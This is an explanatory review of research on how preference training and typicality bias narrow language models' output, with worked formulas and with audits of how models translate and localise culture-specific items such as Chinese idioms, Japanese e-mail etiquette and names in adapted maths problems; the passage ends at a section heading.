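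| Version | Wins against "a lute" | Wins against the explained pipa | Wins against the bare pipa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lute | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A pipa, a Chinese lute | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| A pipa | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the lute to the explained pipa, yet the explained pipa scores highest because everyone prefers it to the bare pipa. If the developer leaves the bare pipa out of the comparisons, the lute scores highest. The norm that training favors can therefore depend on which alternatives the judges saw. The theorem assumes that the developer compares all pairs equally often and has unlimited data, so real scores will follow the rule only roughly.

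Developers can at least look for hidden disagreement among judges. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on data in which some judges had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. A similar drop could be a sign that judges disagree about cultural detail, though it wouldn't show whose view should count.

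Separating the groups during training may also help. In a controlled setting described in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, this raised overall alignment accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

### A taste for familiar text

Judges could also push a model toward dominant norms without having any opinion about the cultural details in a text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar, easy to process and predictable. They cite a good deal of psychology research, including work on the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after encountering it often. They call the resulting skew in preference data typicality bias.

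A base model provides a rough measure of how typical a text is, because it has learned what usually follows what. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for likely text, where α is the strength of the bonus:

r(y) = quality(y) + α × ln reference(y)

Putting this into the solution from earlier gives:

trained(y) ∝ reference(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Raising probabilities to a power greater than one shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. Suppose a model can translate the saying about Cao Cao in three ways: use the English idiom "speak of the devil", keep Cao Cao's name and add a short gloss, or write a plain paraphrase such as "we were just talking about you". The reference model gives these probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the judges consider them equally good apart from the bonus.

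| Strength of the bonus | English idiom | Warlord with a gloss | Plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| α = β | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| α = 3β | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

When α equals β, the power is 2, so the calculation squares the three probabilities and rescales them. The warlord version becomes less probable, although no judge thought it was worse. Training turns what Zhang and colleagues describe as a tiebreaker between equally good answers into a strong preference for one of them.

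Even a small difference in true quality can outweigh this bonus. At α = β = 0.1, the version with the warlord matches the English idiom once its quality advantage reaches about 0.1. Without the bonus, judges would prefer a version with that advantage only 52.6% of the time. Typicality bias therefore matters most where judges are nearly indifferent, as they may be about many small choices in a translated novel, particularly if they don't know the source culture.

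Sharpening favors whichever answer the reference model already produces most often. If the model had given the warlord a probability of 0.5 and the English idiom 0.3, the same formula would have raised the warlord's probability. Sharpening causes narrowing whenever one of several equally good answers starts out more probable than the others, but it causes domestication only if that answer is a domesticated version. If a model translating the pipa sentence for readers in Spain already turned the pipa into a banjo most of the time, sharpening would increase default-culture pull.

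### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed answers of similar quality that differed in how typical they were. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness, and found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was clearly more typical than the other answer than when it was clearly less typical (one standard deviation above versus one below in the difference between the two answers).

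In four other preference datasets, including one that GPT-4 had labeled, the preferred answer was the likelier one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence because most of these datasets have no separate correctness score, so the likelier answers may have been better. The same doubt applies to HelpSteer to a lesser degree, because two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear writing is both more helpful and easier to predict. Some of the measured α may therefore be a reasonable preference for clarity.

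These numbers also can't be used directly in the formula, because it uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the measurement used the average per token (a word or piece of a word). Averaging spreads the effect of one unusual phrase over the whole text. For answers of equal length, the power becomes 1 + α/(β × number of tokens).

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, putting α straight into the original formula gives a power of 6.7, and the English idiom rises from 50% to about 97%. With the average, it rises to about 59% in a ten-token answer and only 51% in a hundred-token one. Typicality bias would then barely affect a single saying in a long translation, although many small shifts across a book could still add up.

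The averaged version might understate the effect on culture-specific items, because a judge may react much more strongly to one unfamiliar word than its share of the text implies. Adding a gloss lowers the probability of the whole answer, as any added words do, but it could raise the average, because "a Chinese lute" may be quite predictable after "a pipa". So the derivation and the measurement could give different results on whether judges' preference for familiar text works against a gloss at all. The HelpSteer results can't settle this, because they concern whole answers to general requests.

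### Recovering variety with a different prompt

If training has sharpened a model's choices without erasing its knowledge, a different prompt might recover the other options. In Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, the prompt requests several answers with a probability for each. A sharpened model returns its most likely story when the prompt requests only one. When the prompt requests a set with probabilities, the most likely response is a range of stories, which may resemble what the model learned in pretraining.

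One of the paper's examples shows the original problem. Asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model answered each of three ordinary requests with a story about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her side of the bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote stories about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

In a poem-writing test on Tülu 3 70B, Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for several responses with their probabilities, kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity after DPO, compared with 23.8% for an ordinary request. Diversity here means how much the poems differed in meaning, as scored automatically. Human raters also found the outputs more varied, but not all of the gain came from the probabilities. On a four-point scale, the variety of jokes rose from 1.83 with single requests to 2.93 when the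 prompt asked for several jokes, and to 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. For stories, asking for several made almost no difference, while adding probabilities raised the score from 2.76 to 3.06.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from prompting with probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. Its baseline prompt asked only for all the answers. For GPT-4o, a hundred answers from that prompt covered 92.8% of the valid ones, while a version with probabilities covered 87.2%. The probabilities helped a small Llama model slightly. Much of the gain in diversity seems to come from asking for more than one answer, at least when the answers are short facts.

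The underlying idea that the knowledge survives has better support. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, but gave the right proportions when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply. A model that always writes "lute" may likewise be able to report that "pipa" was an option.

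A list of translations with probabilities would help a translator who wants to see alternatives, but it wouldn't make the output less conventional by default. When Zhang and colleagues asked for American states with probabilities, the results were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The list of translations would presumably also reflect the web, including its cultural imbalances. If the web rarely mentions pipas, the pipa will get a low probability, and a user who takes the top suggestion will still get a lute. The method also takes more computing time, and Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes lowered the quality of weaker models' answers.

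### Where the theory stops

The theory predicts that training will exaggerate whatever preference the judges have, whether or not it favors domestication. If 70% of judges preferred the pipa, the calculation that gave 99.98% lutes would give 99.98% pipas. Only evidence about actual judges can show what they prefer. Judges who see the source text may choose differently from those who see only two English sentences, and readers of literary fiction may choose differently from people checking subtitles.

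The equations also describe an optimum that real training doesn't reach. Xiao and colleagues assume that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one. In practice, developers stop training early, partly to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. This leaves the model closer to its starting point, so the 99.98% is better read as a sign of which way training pushes the model than as a prediction of where it will end up.

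Judges will have seen few pairs that differ in a cultural choice such as lute or pipa, so a reward model has to score most of these choices by generalizing from other comparisons. The worked examples simplify this by giving every version its own score, as though judges had compared them directly. A reward model may penalize the pipa, even if no judge has ever rejected one, because it has learned from thousands of unrelated examples that simpler wording wins, or it may favour the pipa because it has learned that specific detail wins.

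The derivation of typicality bias also simplifies the starting point by using the same reference model to measure what is typical and to anchor the training. The reference model has normally been through SFT, so judges might reward what is typical of ordinary text while the penalty keeps the model close to the SFT examples. Where those two disagree, training produces a compromise between them rather than simply a sharpened version of the reference model. SFT can also narrow a model's output by itself. Jang and colleagues found that the tuned version of Mistral 7B, whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF, was much worse than its base model at producing a requested mix of answers.

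Some models' answers vary more than people's on some tasks. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared how varied the answers of four small instruction-tuned models and of people are. On opinion surveys, three of the models repeated their own answers to a question about 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people in the same demographic group agreed with one another, while the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, judged by how similar pairs of solutions were, two of the models produced a wider range of solutions than human programmers did.

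Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers, which moved variety toward the human level whether it had started above or below. On the surveys, about 3,000 examples were enough to bring all four models within 10% of the human level, although the best-matched model first became more repetitive when trained on very few examples. The experiment doesn't isolate preference training, and survey answers are much simpler than translated stories, but it shows that a finished model's variety depends on the task and the training data.

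## Audits of translation: which way models lean with culture-specific items

Researchers can check whether trained models turn pipas into lutes by having them translate a set of texts and examining the results. Two audits of this kind from 2026 measured different things, so their findings could both be true of the same translation even though they seem to conflict. In one, models translating a Chinese classic into Japanese mostly domesticated its cultural references. In the other, models translating novels in twelve directions stayed closer to the source unless prompted to adapt.

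### A Chinese classic in Japanese

In *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, Yiming Wang and Jiayuan Di had eight models translate 500 short passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber* into Japanese. Scholars treat this eighteenth-century novel about a wealthy family as an encyclopedia of classical Chinese culture because it contains so much food, ritual and wordplay. The passages cover nature, religion, material objects, language and social life, with a hundred on each. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The human reference was a heavily annotated translation by Ito Sohei, who worked on it for nearly fifty years.

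Wang and Di sorted the models' translations into four groups by strategy. The table shows each strategy applied to a remark that someone has become a *xiang bobo* (literally "fragrant bun"), meaning a person everybody wants.

| Strategy | What it covers | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication | Substituting, generalising or using a functional equivalent | "in great demand" or "popular" |
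| Foreignization | Translating literally or borrowing the word | "a hot bun" |
| Hybrid | Keeping the item and explaining it | "a hot bun (meaning a popular person)" |
| Other | Leaving the item out or inventing something new | No mention of it |

Each model used domestication alone or foreignization alone in a combined total of more than 80% of cases, and clearly preferred domestication. The models therefore seldom combined the two strategies. Ito did so by writing "piping-hot bun" and adding in brackets that it means a popular person.

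None of the eight models kept the bun in translation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini used *hipparidako*, a Japanese idiom for someone in great demand that probably comes from octopuses stretched out to dry. DeepSeek-R1 used another idiom, about many hands pulling. The other five wrote that the person was popular or that people made much of him. Wang and Di object that these plainer versions weaken the sense of competition, but Claude's adds that people are fighting over him.

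The octopus replaces a Chinese image with a Japanese one, which is domestication in the ordinary sense. "Popular" is not particularly Japanese, and Davies would call it globalisation. Because the coding scheme counts both as domestication, a model could appear to domesticate heavily without adding any Japanese references.

Most models kept some other images. Six of the eight kept both the rice and the porridge in the novel's proverb that even a clever wife can't make porridge without rice. DeepSeek-R1 replaced the proverb with a Japanese one about being unable to wave sleeves one doesn't have, and Gemini wrote that nobody can do business without capital. Six models also kept the tall lampstand in a saying that Baoyu, the novel's hero, lights up other people but not himself.

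Wang and Di chose these passages as illustrations, so the passages can't show how often models keep an image in general. They do suggest one reason why models keep some images and not others. A reader can work out what the porridge and the lampstand mean from a literal translation, but "he has become a hot bun" would puzzle most Japanese readers without an explanation, and the models rarely added one to a literal image.

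Some losses also come from misunderstanding. Omissions were less than 5.4% of any model's output, but mistranslations were 25% to 36% for the three best models and 53% for DeepSeek-R1. In one passage, a speaker mentions a grave for flowers in an out-of-the-way corner. Four models described the corner as strange or misshapen, and one of them, Qwen3 without its reasoning mode, had the speaker visiting a grave there. The flowers disappeared because the model misread the sentence, not because it preferred something familiar to Japanese readers.

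The strategy results also have no human baseline, because Wang and Di coded only the models' translations. Ito's bun shows only how one translator handled one phrase. Wang and Di chose his version over a more accessible one in modern Japanese by Inami Ryoichi, which might also have contained a good deal of domestication. Unless both human translations are coded the same way, the study can show that models lean toward domestication, but not that they do so more than people.

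### What the expert raters valued

Eight Chinese and eight Japanese raters scored the translations without knowing which ones came from models. Half of each group were graduate students and half were professors, and all specialised in the other country's literature or culture. On a five-point scale, the models averaged 3.64 overall, with individual models between 3.30 and 3.89, while Ito's translation scored 4.27.

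| Kind of passage | Average of the models | Ito's translation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material objects | 3.87 | 4.39 | 0.52 |
| Nature | 3.82 | 4.33 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 3.64 | 4.23 | 0.59 |
| Language | 3.47 | 4.17 | 0.70 |
| Social life | 3.40 | 4.23 | 0.83 |

Ito also scored a little lower on language and social life than on objects, so those passages were probably harder for everyone. But the models fell further behind Ito on those passages, especially on social life. Wang and Di attribute this to etiquette and honorific speech. Unlike recognising a piece of clothing, translating these correctly requires working out the relationships between the characters.

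The raters disagreed most about readability, which only the Japanese raters scored. The students gave Ito's translation 3.70 and the professors gave it 4.52. The students rated some of the models' translations more readable than Ito's. According to interviews afterwards, students mostly judged how easily a passage read, while professors considered whether its style suited a classical novel. Models tended to write more colloquially, which the students liked and the professors often thought inappropriate.

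Only four students and four professors produced these readability scores, so the exact gap may not hold for larger groups. Still, if their comparisons were used for preference training, the students' would push a model toward the modern, colloquial style it already tended to use, and the professors' would push it toward an older one. Both groups were Japanese readers with expert knowledge of Chinese literature, so recruiting judges from the audience culture, or even specialists, wouldn't determine which style the training rewards.

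Raters' priorities also differed by nationality. Chinese raters put more weight on faithfulness to the source culture, and Japanese raters on whether the wording suited Japanese culture. Neither group gave consistently lower cultural scores, since each was harsher on some models and more lenient on others. The groups also ranked the eight models in broadly similar orders, so raters can agree about which model is better while disagreeing about how it should translate culture-specific items.

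### Novels in twelve directions

Yuan and colleagues tested a much wider range of languages. Their benchmark, CanMT, covers twelve translation directions, including English to Spanish, Russian to Chinese and Chinese to Japanese. It contains 1,470 sentences with culture-specific items, drawn from books such as *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina*, *The Great Gatsby* and the Chinese novel *To Live*.

The researchers' two more specific prompts borrow terms from the translation scholar Peter Newmark. The semantic prompt told the model to stay close to the source wording, and the communicative prompt told it to adapt idioms and culture-specific items. Most models' ordinary translations were more similar to their semantic translations than to their communicative ones. This held when the researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

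This comparison shows where the ordinary translation lies between two others by the same model, but not how close any of them is to the source. Suppose a model translates the saying about Cao Cao as "speak of the devil" under both the ordinary and semantic prompts, and as "look who just walked in" under the communicative prompt. The ordinary translation would match the semantic one exactly, even though none of the three mentions Cao Cao.

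The measure also covers whole sentences. If a model changes "pipa" to "lute" in a thirty-word sentence, the similarity score may barely move, and a change in sentence structure could easily affect it more. The result is therefore better evidence that models avoid free rewriting than that they keep culture-specific items.

The prompts may have made models less likely to keep an item and explain it. In the ordinary condition, Yuan and colleagues asked for only the translated text "without any explanation". They presumably wanted to stop models from commenting on their translations, but the instruction could also apply to a gloss such as "a pipa, a Chinese lute". Without glosses, a model would be left with either an unexplained foreign word or a familiar substitute.

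### Why the two audits differ

Different languages could explain part of the conflict. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, stories and religious ideas, so a translator can carry a term such as "flower grave" into Japanese almost unchanged, and can also find a ready Japanese equivalent for many Chinese expressions. Ito, for example, translated the Chinese underworld using the Japanese name for the court of King Yama, a judge of the dead whom both traditions recognise. English lacks such close equivalents, so a model translating into English might have to choose between a literal rendering and a looser one.

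CanMT also includes Chinese-to-Japanese translation, so a separate similarity result for that direction would help test this explanation, but the published comparison groups results by model. Even if models did behave differently in that direction, the difference might come from the kind of book rather than the languages.

The two studies used different kinds of passages. Wang and Di had graduate students search an eighteenth-century novel for culturally loaded segments. A fifth of the final set are idioms, proverbs and other set expressions, which give a model many chances to replace an image with a familiar saying. Yuan and colleagues used models to find culture-specific items in several novels, then selected a varied sample of sentences. Their items include place names and institutions, which often have an accepted translation that raises no question of domestication.

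Both teams also chose famous books that already had several translations. The models' pretraining data may have included some of these, so the models could be repeating a professional translator's solution. A less well-known book would better show how models handle items whose translations they haven't memorized.

Definitions probably account for more of the conflict. Under Wang and Di's scheme, translating the bun as "popular" is domestication because the word is more general. But it keeps the main point of the remark, and a model told to preserve the meaning could produce much the same sentence. Wang and Di would then record domestication, while the other team would record an ordinary translation that closely matches the semantic one.

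A similar problem occurs at the other end of the scale, because Wang and Di count literal translation as foreignization. Their case studies include a Chinese phrase that combines "praise" with the numbers three and four to suggest a lot of praise. DeepSeek-V3 translated it literally, as praising three people and commending four. This is close to the Chinese wording but, as with "Have you eaten?", it hides what was cultural about the phrase.

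The two audits are therefore compatible, since a model may follow a sentence's structure and content quite closely and still flatten its idioms or replace them with familiar ones. A stronger test would apply the strategy coding to the ordinary, semantic and communicative versions of the same passages, and to several human translations. It would also code "in great demand" separately from "popular", because only one of these Japanese renderings adds something from the audience culture.

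### What the cultural adaptation score rewards

Yuan and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano score each translation from 1 to 7 on five criteria. For one of these, cultural adaptation, they cite Venuti, who argued against translating foreign texts into fluent, familiar prose. This criterion is why they prefer "speak of the devil" to "It is truly speaking Cao Cao, Cao Cao arrives".

The translation that keeps the warlord fares worse in this comparison partly because it is barely English. A fairer comparison would use "Mention Cao Cao and the old warlord is at your door", which keeps the Chinese image in a readable sentence. The example rewards domestication over clumsy literalness and gives no guidance on how to score a well-written foreignized version.

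The full instructions are more balanced than the example, because they say a translation should both fit the audience culture and retain core cultural elements to earn the top score. But Yuan and colleagues also tell the judge to imagine being a reader from the audience culture, and say that a standard, accepted translation can deserve the highest score. That makes sense for the name of a city or a government office, but for a proverb it could favour an expression readers already know over one that shows them something new.

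Other criteria reward staying with the source. In the example for contextual accuracy, the pipa is a better choice than the banjo, and the fidelity criterion covers literal meaning. Yuan and colleagues average all five criteria, so a translation can gain points for being familiar and lose them for departing from the source. Grok-4.1's overall score of 5.18, the highest in the main comparison, shows that the judge rated its translations highly, but not whether they lean toward the source or the audience.

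The results for the different prompts raise further doubt about what the cultural adaptation score measures. Across twelve model configurations, asking for adaptation changed the score by −0.10 to +0.09, with an average change of about zero. The same prompt raised naturalness in eleven configurations and lowered fidelity in ten. GPT-4o's cultural adaptation score rose by 0.02 when it was asked to adapt and by 0.07 when it was asked to stay close to the source. These differences are small, but a score that measured domestication should have responded more clearly to a request for it. The judge may mostly reward translations that handle the item competently, whichever strategy they use.

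Scores from an automatic judge are also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.39 between GPT-5-nano and human scores for cultural adaptation, close to the 0.42 between the two human annotators. However, the comparison with the model left out translations on which the annotators differed by more than two points, which are likely to include some of the most contested choices.

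The judge did slightly better with a human reference translation to consult; without one, the correlation fell to 0.36. But a judge with a reference might penalize a translation for handling a culture-specific item in a different but equally good way. In the *Red Chamber* audit, Wang and Di gave their two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, no reference. The judges' rankings of the eight models agreed only modestly with the experts' rankings, with correlations below 0.5, and their scores for individual passages were barely related to the experts' scores. Judges like these are unreliable for deciding which model translates best, and nearly useless for deciding whether a translation should have kept a particular culture-specific item.

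### Fluent grammar and familiar culture

Another way to audit translations is to check whether more fluent ones preserve less of the original, as the theorists who contrasted fluency with faithfulness would expect. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) examined this in 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in sixteen source languages. The English versions came from human translators, Google Translate and TranslateGemma, a language model specialised for translation.

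To measure fluency, they replaced every word with a tag for its part of speech and trained a classifier to tell translated paragraphs from those originally written in English. A translation counts as fluent if the classifier rates it as likely to be original English. To measure faithfulness, they used COMET-KIWI, which automatically estimates a translation's quality by comparing it with its source. Longer paragraphs tended to score lower on both measures, so they adjusted for length.

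Griebel and Underwood found a slight trade-off between fluency and faithfulness in human translations but not in the language model's, the opposite of what they had expected. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between the two was −0.078 for human translations, −0.051 for Google Translate and +0.013 for the language model, TranslateGemma. Even the human correlation is tiny, so a paragraph's fluency hardly helps predict its faithfulness.

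This is some evidence against the idea that every gain in fluency loses part of the source. But it can't show what happens to culture-specific items, because once tags replace the words, "She is playing the pipa" and "She is playing the banjo" are identical inputs to the classifier. COMET-KIWI, the measure of faithfulness, does use the words, but Griebel and Underwood suspect that it partly rewards translations for following the wording and structure of the source. If so, part of the small trade-off could come from rewarding literal translation.

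The human translations also looked more like original English. About 27.5% of them scored above 0.5 for fluency, compared with 21.4% of Google's and 15.3% of TranslateGemma's. If domestication means resembling novels written in English, the language model's translations were therefore grammatically less domesticated than the human ones.

However, the comparison novels date from 1800 to 1930. Some of the human translations may come from the same period, or their translators may have imitated its style. TranslateGemma's lower score could mean that its translations keep some of the foreign sentence structure, or just that the model writes modern English. A comparison with recent English novels would help separate these explanations.

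### American manners in Japanese e-mails

Manners are harder to spot than proverbs and instruments, and a translation can get every object right but keep the wrong manners. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Helene Tenzer, Oumnia Abidi and Stefan Feuerriegel had GPT-4.5 translate five e-mails from an American employee to a supervisor. The employee asks for more time, declines an event outside working hours, disagrees with a timeline, apologises for incorrect data and says thank you.

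The researchers used three prompts. In the first, they asked only for a translation into Japanese. In the second, they explained that the recipient was a Japanese supervisor and asked for language that followed Japanese communication norms. In the third, they also described those norms, including job titles, opening phrases, apologies and indirect refusals. The table shows how often several features appeared, followed by fifty native Japanese speakers' average rating of how appropriate the e-mails were.

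| Feature | English originals | Plain prompt | Audience named | Etiquette explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Phrasing centred on the speaker | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensifiers, mostly in thanks and apologies | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Appropriateness, from 1 to 7 | – | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |

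With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 dropped almost every "I", as Japanese writers normally do, but kept the American habit of using first names with a supervisor and only added polite suffixes to them. This fits the finding that ordinary translations stay fairly close to the source. It also shows that a model can adapt one part of a text to the audience's culture while leaving another part recognisably American.

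GPT-4.5 may have copied the first names from the e-mails, or it may treat American manners as the default. Because the source text is American, we can't tell which. The same problem arises with an American article translated into Swahili.

The detailed prompt could also change what the sender was admitting to. In the English request for more time, the employee explains that a dashboard maintained by a colleague is out of date. In the Japanese version, the employee also apologises for "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and her co-authors treat this as self-deprecation that makes the request easier to accept in Japan. That may well be right, but the employee is now also accepting blame that wasn't in the original, and a sender who couldn't read Japanese would be unable to tell.

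The native speakers couldn't have noticed it either, because they saw only the translations. Their ratings measure how well each version suited Japanese expectations, as Tenzer and colleagues intended, but not whether the sender's meaning survived. The improvement was also modest. Naming the audience in one sentence raised the rating by 0.20, and adding the etiquette lesson raised it by a further 0.11, which was not statistically significant. That one sentence seems to have brought most of the benefit, at least for a language and culture that the model already handled well.

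### Reasoning modes and the missing training comparison

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, domesticated more often than other models in the *Red Chamber* audit. Developers usually give such models additional reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference. But Wang and Di compared small groups of models from different companies, whose data and training also differ in many other ways.

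DeepSeek, Qwen3 and OpenAI models appeared in both the reasoning and non-reasoning groups. With reasoning, Qwen3's accuracy score rose from 3.60 to 3.93, but its readability score fell from 3.40 to 3.31. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini also scored higher than GPT-4.1 on accuracy (4.00 against 3.75) and lower on readability (3.72 against 3.94). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on both accuracy (3.51 against 3.92) and readability (3.48 against 3.67). Readability was lower with reasoning in all three pairs, which suggests that reasoning doesn't simply make models put readers first.

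CanMT's results resemble those for Qwen3. Yuan and colleagues found that switching on reasoning raised the overall scores of four Qwen3 models and the translation model Seed-X by 0.09 to 0.18. Fidelity improved most and naturalness least. These are quality scores, so they don't directly contradict the strategy labels from the *Red Chamber* audit, but they make it unlikely that reasoning has a single effect on how models treat a source culture.

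Lack of knowledge can't explain every loss. Yuan and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about how to translate culture-specific items. Models translated better when they knew the answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, contextual accuracy averaged 5.11 on sentences where it answered every question correctly and 4.52 on the others. But some translations were poor even when the model had picked the right rendering. Preference training could cause this gap between knowledge and translation by making a familiar choice more likely than one the model knows to be better. Another possible explanation is that recognising a good translation in a list of four is easier than producing it in the middle of a sentence.

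None of these designs isolates the effect of preference training. The *Red Chamber* audit compares finished products. The e-mail study keeps the model fixed and changes the prompt, so it can't show what training did. Google Translate and TranslateGemma differ in far more than their exposure to human preferences. CanMT comes closest because it includes Seed-X-PPO-7B, whose name refers to a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test a version from before that stage.

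A base model might also have dropped the bun. Japanese writers use *hipparidako* to describe people in demand, and a model can learn that usage from ordinary Japanese text without preference training.

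## Audits of localisation and rewriting: what models change, keep and repeat

A model that adapts a text for a new audience changes some names, foods, customs and jokes and keeps others, and researchers can count these decisions. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026) counts 6,489 of them in maths problems that three models adapted for schoolchildren in India, Pakistan and Italy.

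### Sixty maths problems in seven languages

The 60 problems came from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school maths word problems in English. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adapted each one for pupils in India (in Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi), Pakistan (in Sindhi and Urdu) and Italy (in Sicilian and Italian), producing 1,260 versions. The prompt gave the model the role of an elementary school maths teacher in the relevant country, with instructions to translate the problem to fit the pupils' cultural context, but didn't specify what to change.

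Suchdev and Lovato matched each name, food, currency, place and similar item in the original with its counterpart in the adaptation. They recorded whether the model had preserved it, localised it, made it more general, turned it into a different type of thing or left it out. In one problem, the tooth fairy pays a girl called Sharon in dollars. Claude's Sicilian version kept the tooth fairy but renamed the girl Carmela and changed the dollars to euros.

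A second annotator relabelled a 15% sample and agreed with the original label 91% of the time. The labels therefore seem to be a reliable record of what changed, but they don't measure whether the changes were good. Neither annotator knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, so they relied on machine translation back into English and on colleagues who knew the languages or regions.

The three models treated an item the same way in 62.5% of cases but used the same wording in only 33.5%. For example, all three might replace "Sarah" for Italian pupils but choose different names, such as Giulia, Sofia and Chiara. Claude localised the most and GPT-4.1 preserved the most, so a teacher who switches models also changes which people and places the pupils read about.

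### Measuring lost variety with entropy

Disagreement between models doesn't mean that any one of them is varied. To measure variety, Suchdev and Lovato used Shannon entropy, which expresses how hard it is to guess an item picked at random from a collection. If p is the share of the collection that each different item takes up, the formula is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The result is in bits. The table shows the entropy of the names in four short problems.

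| Names in the four problems | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Sharon, Tom, Maria, Kevin | 2 bits |
| Ahmed, Ahmed, Sara, Sara | 1 bit |
| Ahmed, Ahmed, Ahmed, Sara | 0.81 bits |
| Ahmed, Ahmed, Ahmed, Ahmed | 0 bits |

Losing one bit of entropy is like halving the number of equally common names. Entropy doesn't depend on what the names are, so four names from one religious community score the same as four from four different communities.

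The adaptations had lower entropy than the English problems in all 21 combinations of language and model. Averaged across item types, the decrease ranged from 0.06 bits for Gemini in Sicilian to 0.30 bits for Gemini in Hindi. For Gemini in Italian and Sicilian, the margin of error included no change.

Those averages combine very different results for different types of item. Personal names lost 2.64 bits on average, which is like going from 50 equally common names to about eight. Life events such as weddings lost 0.59 bits and cooking and meals lost 0.46, while many other types hardly changed. The narrowing is therefore mostly in names, where it is severe. A problem about Ahmed is suitable for a class in Karachi, but a pupil who works through a whole book of such problems will see the same name repeatedly.

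Sharpening by preference training could produce this pattern, but so could several other things.

The sampling temperature is one of them. Suchdev and Lovato set it to 0.7, which makes likely choices even more likely. If a model's probabilities for three short names were 50%, 30% and 20%, this setting would change them to about 57%, 28% and 15%. Over dozens of problems, that alone would reduce variety.

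The model also presumably adapted each problem without seeing the others, so unlike a teacher writing a worksheet, it had no way to check whether it had already used Ahmed. But several people wrote the original problems, and one busy teacher adapting all 60 might also reuse a few favourite names.

Some of the smaller losses may come from how they were measured. The researchers compared items after Google Translate had turned them back into English. If it translated both roti and naan as "bread", the two foods would count as one. Currency shows a similar problem. Entropy for money fell by about 0.9 bits in Urdu and Sindhi but hardly changed in Hindi and Punjabi. A likely reason is that the English problems use both "$" and "dollars", while the Pakistani versions write "rupees" for both, a change that takes nothing away from pupils.

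The audit didn't compare the models with teachers adapting the same problems, or with base models. It used a single prompt and mid-2025 versions of the models, which newer ones have since replaced. It is good evidence that these models narrowed the range of names, but it can't show whether they did so more than teachers would, or which stage of training caused the narrowing.

### Surface changes and the wrong Bengal

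Most individual changes domesticated the text, as the prompt had requested. The models localised 96% of personal names, 94% of currency names and 87% of foods. They preserved nearly all roles, such as "student", and 93% of life events.

They also kept American school grades. "Third-graders" remained third-graders in every language, although the equivalent is Standard 3 in India, Class 3 in Pakistan and *terza elementare* in Italy. A child would probably understand the phrase, so the harm is small. The cause could be default-culture pull or simply the wording of the American source, as with the first names in the Japanese e-mails.

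An Easter egg hunt was harder to adapt. In Urdu and Sindhi versions it became an egg-searching competition on Eid, which has no such custom. These versions changed the holiday but kept the activity, so the scene belongs to neither culture. A teacher might instead have written about children counting their *eidi*, the money older relatives give them at Eid. That would have kept the arithmetic and described something pupils do.

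The Bengali versions are the clearest case of default-culture pull, though the default is Bangladeshi rather than American. The prompt specified pupils in India, but the models used the Bangladeshi taka instead of the rupee in 77 of 101 cases (76.2%). In Hindi they always used the rupee. One Bengali version also replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. The song is a weaker example than the currency because its author, Rabindranath Tagore, came from Calcutta and Indian Bengalis know his work well.

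More Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh than in India, so Bengali text online may well mention the taka more often than the rupee. If so, the models' default depends partly on the language, and people who share a language with a larger neighbouring population are likely to receive that population's cultural references in place of their own. Checking only for misplaced American references would miss this.

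### Inferring a user's country without using it

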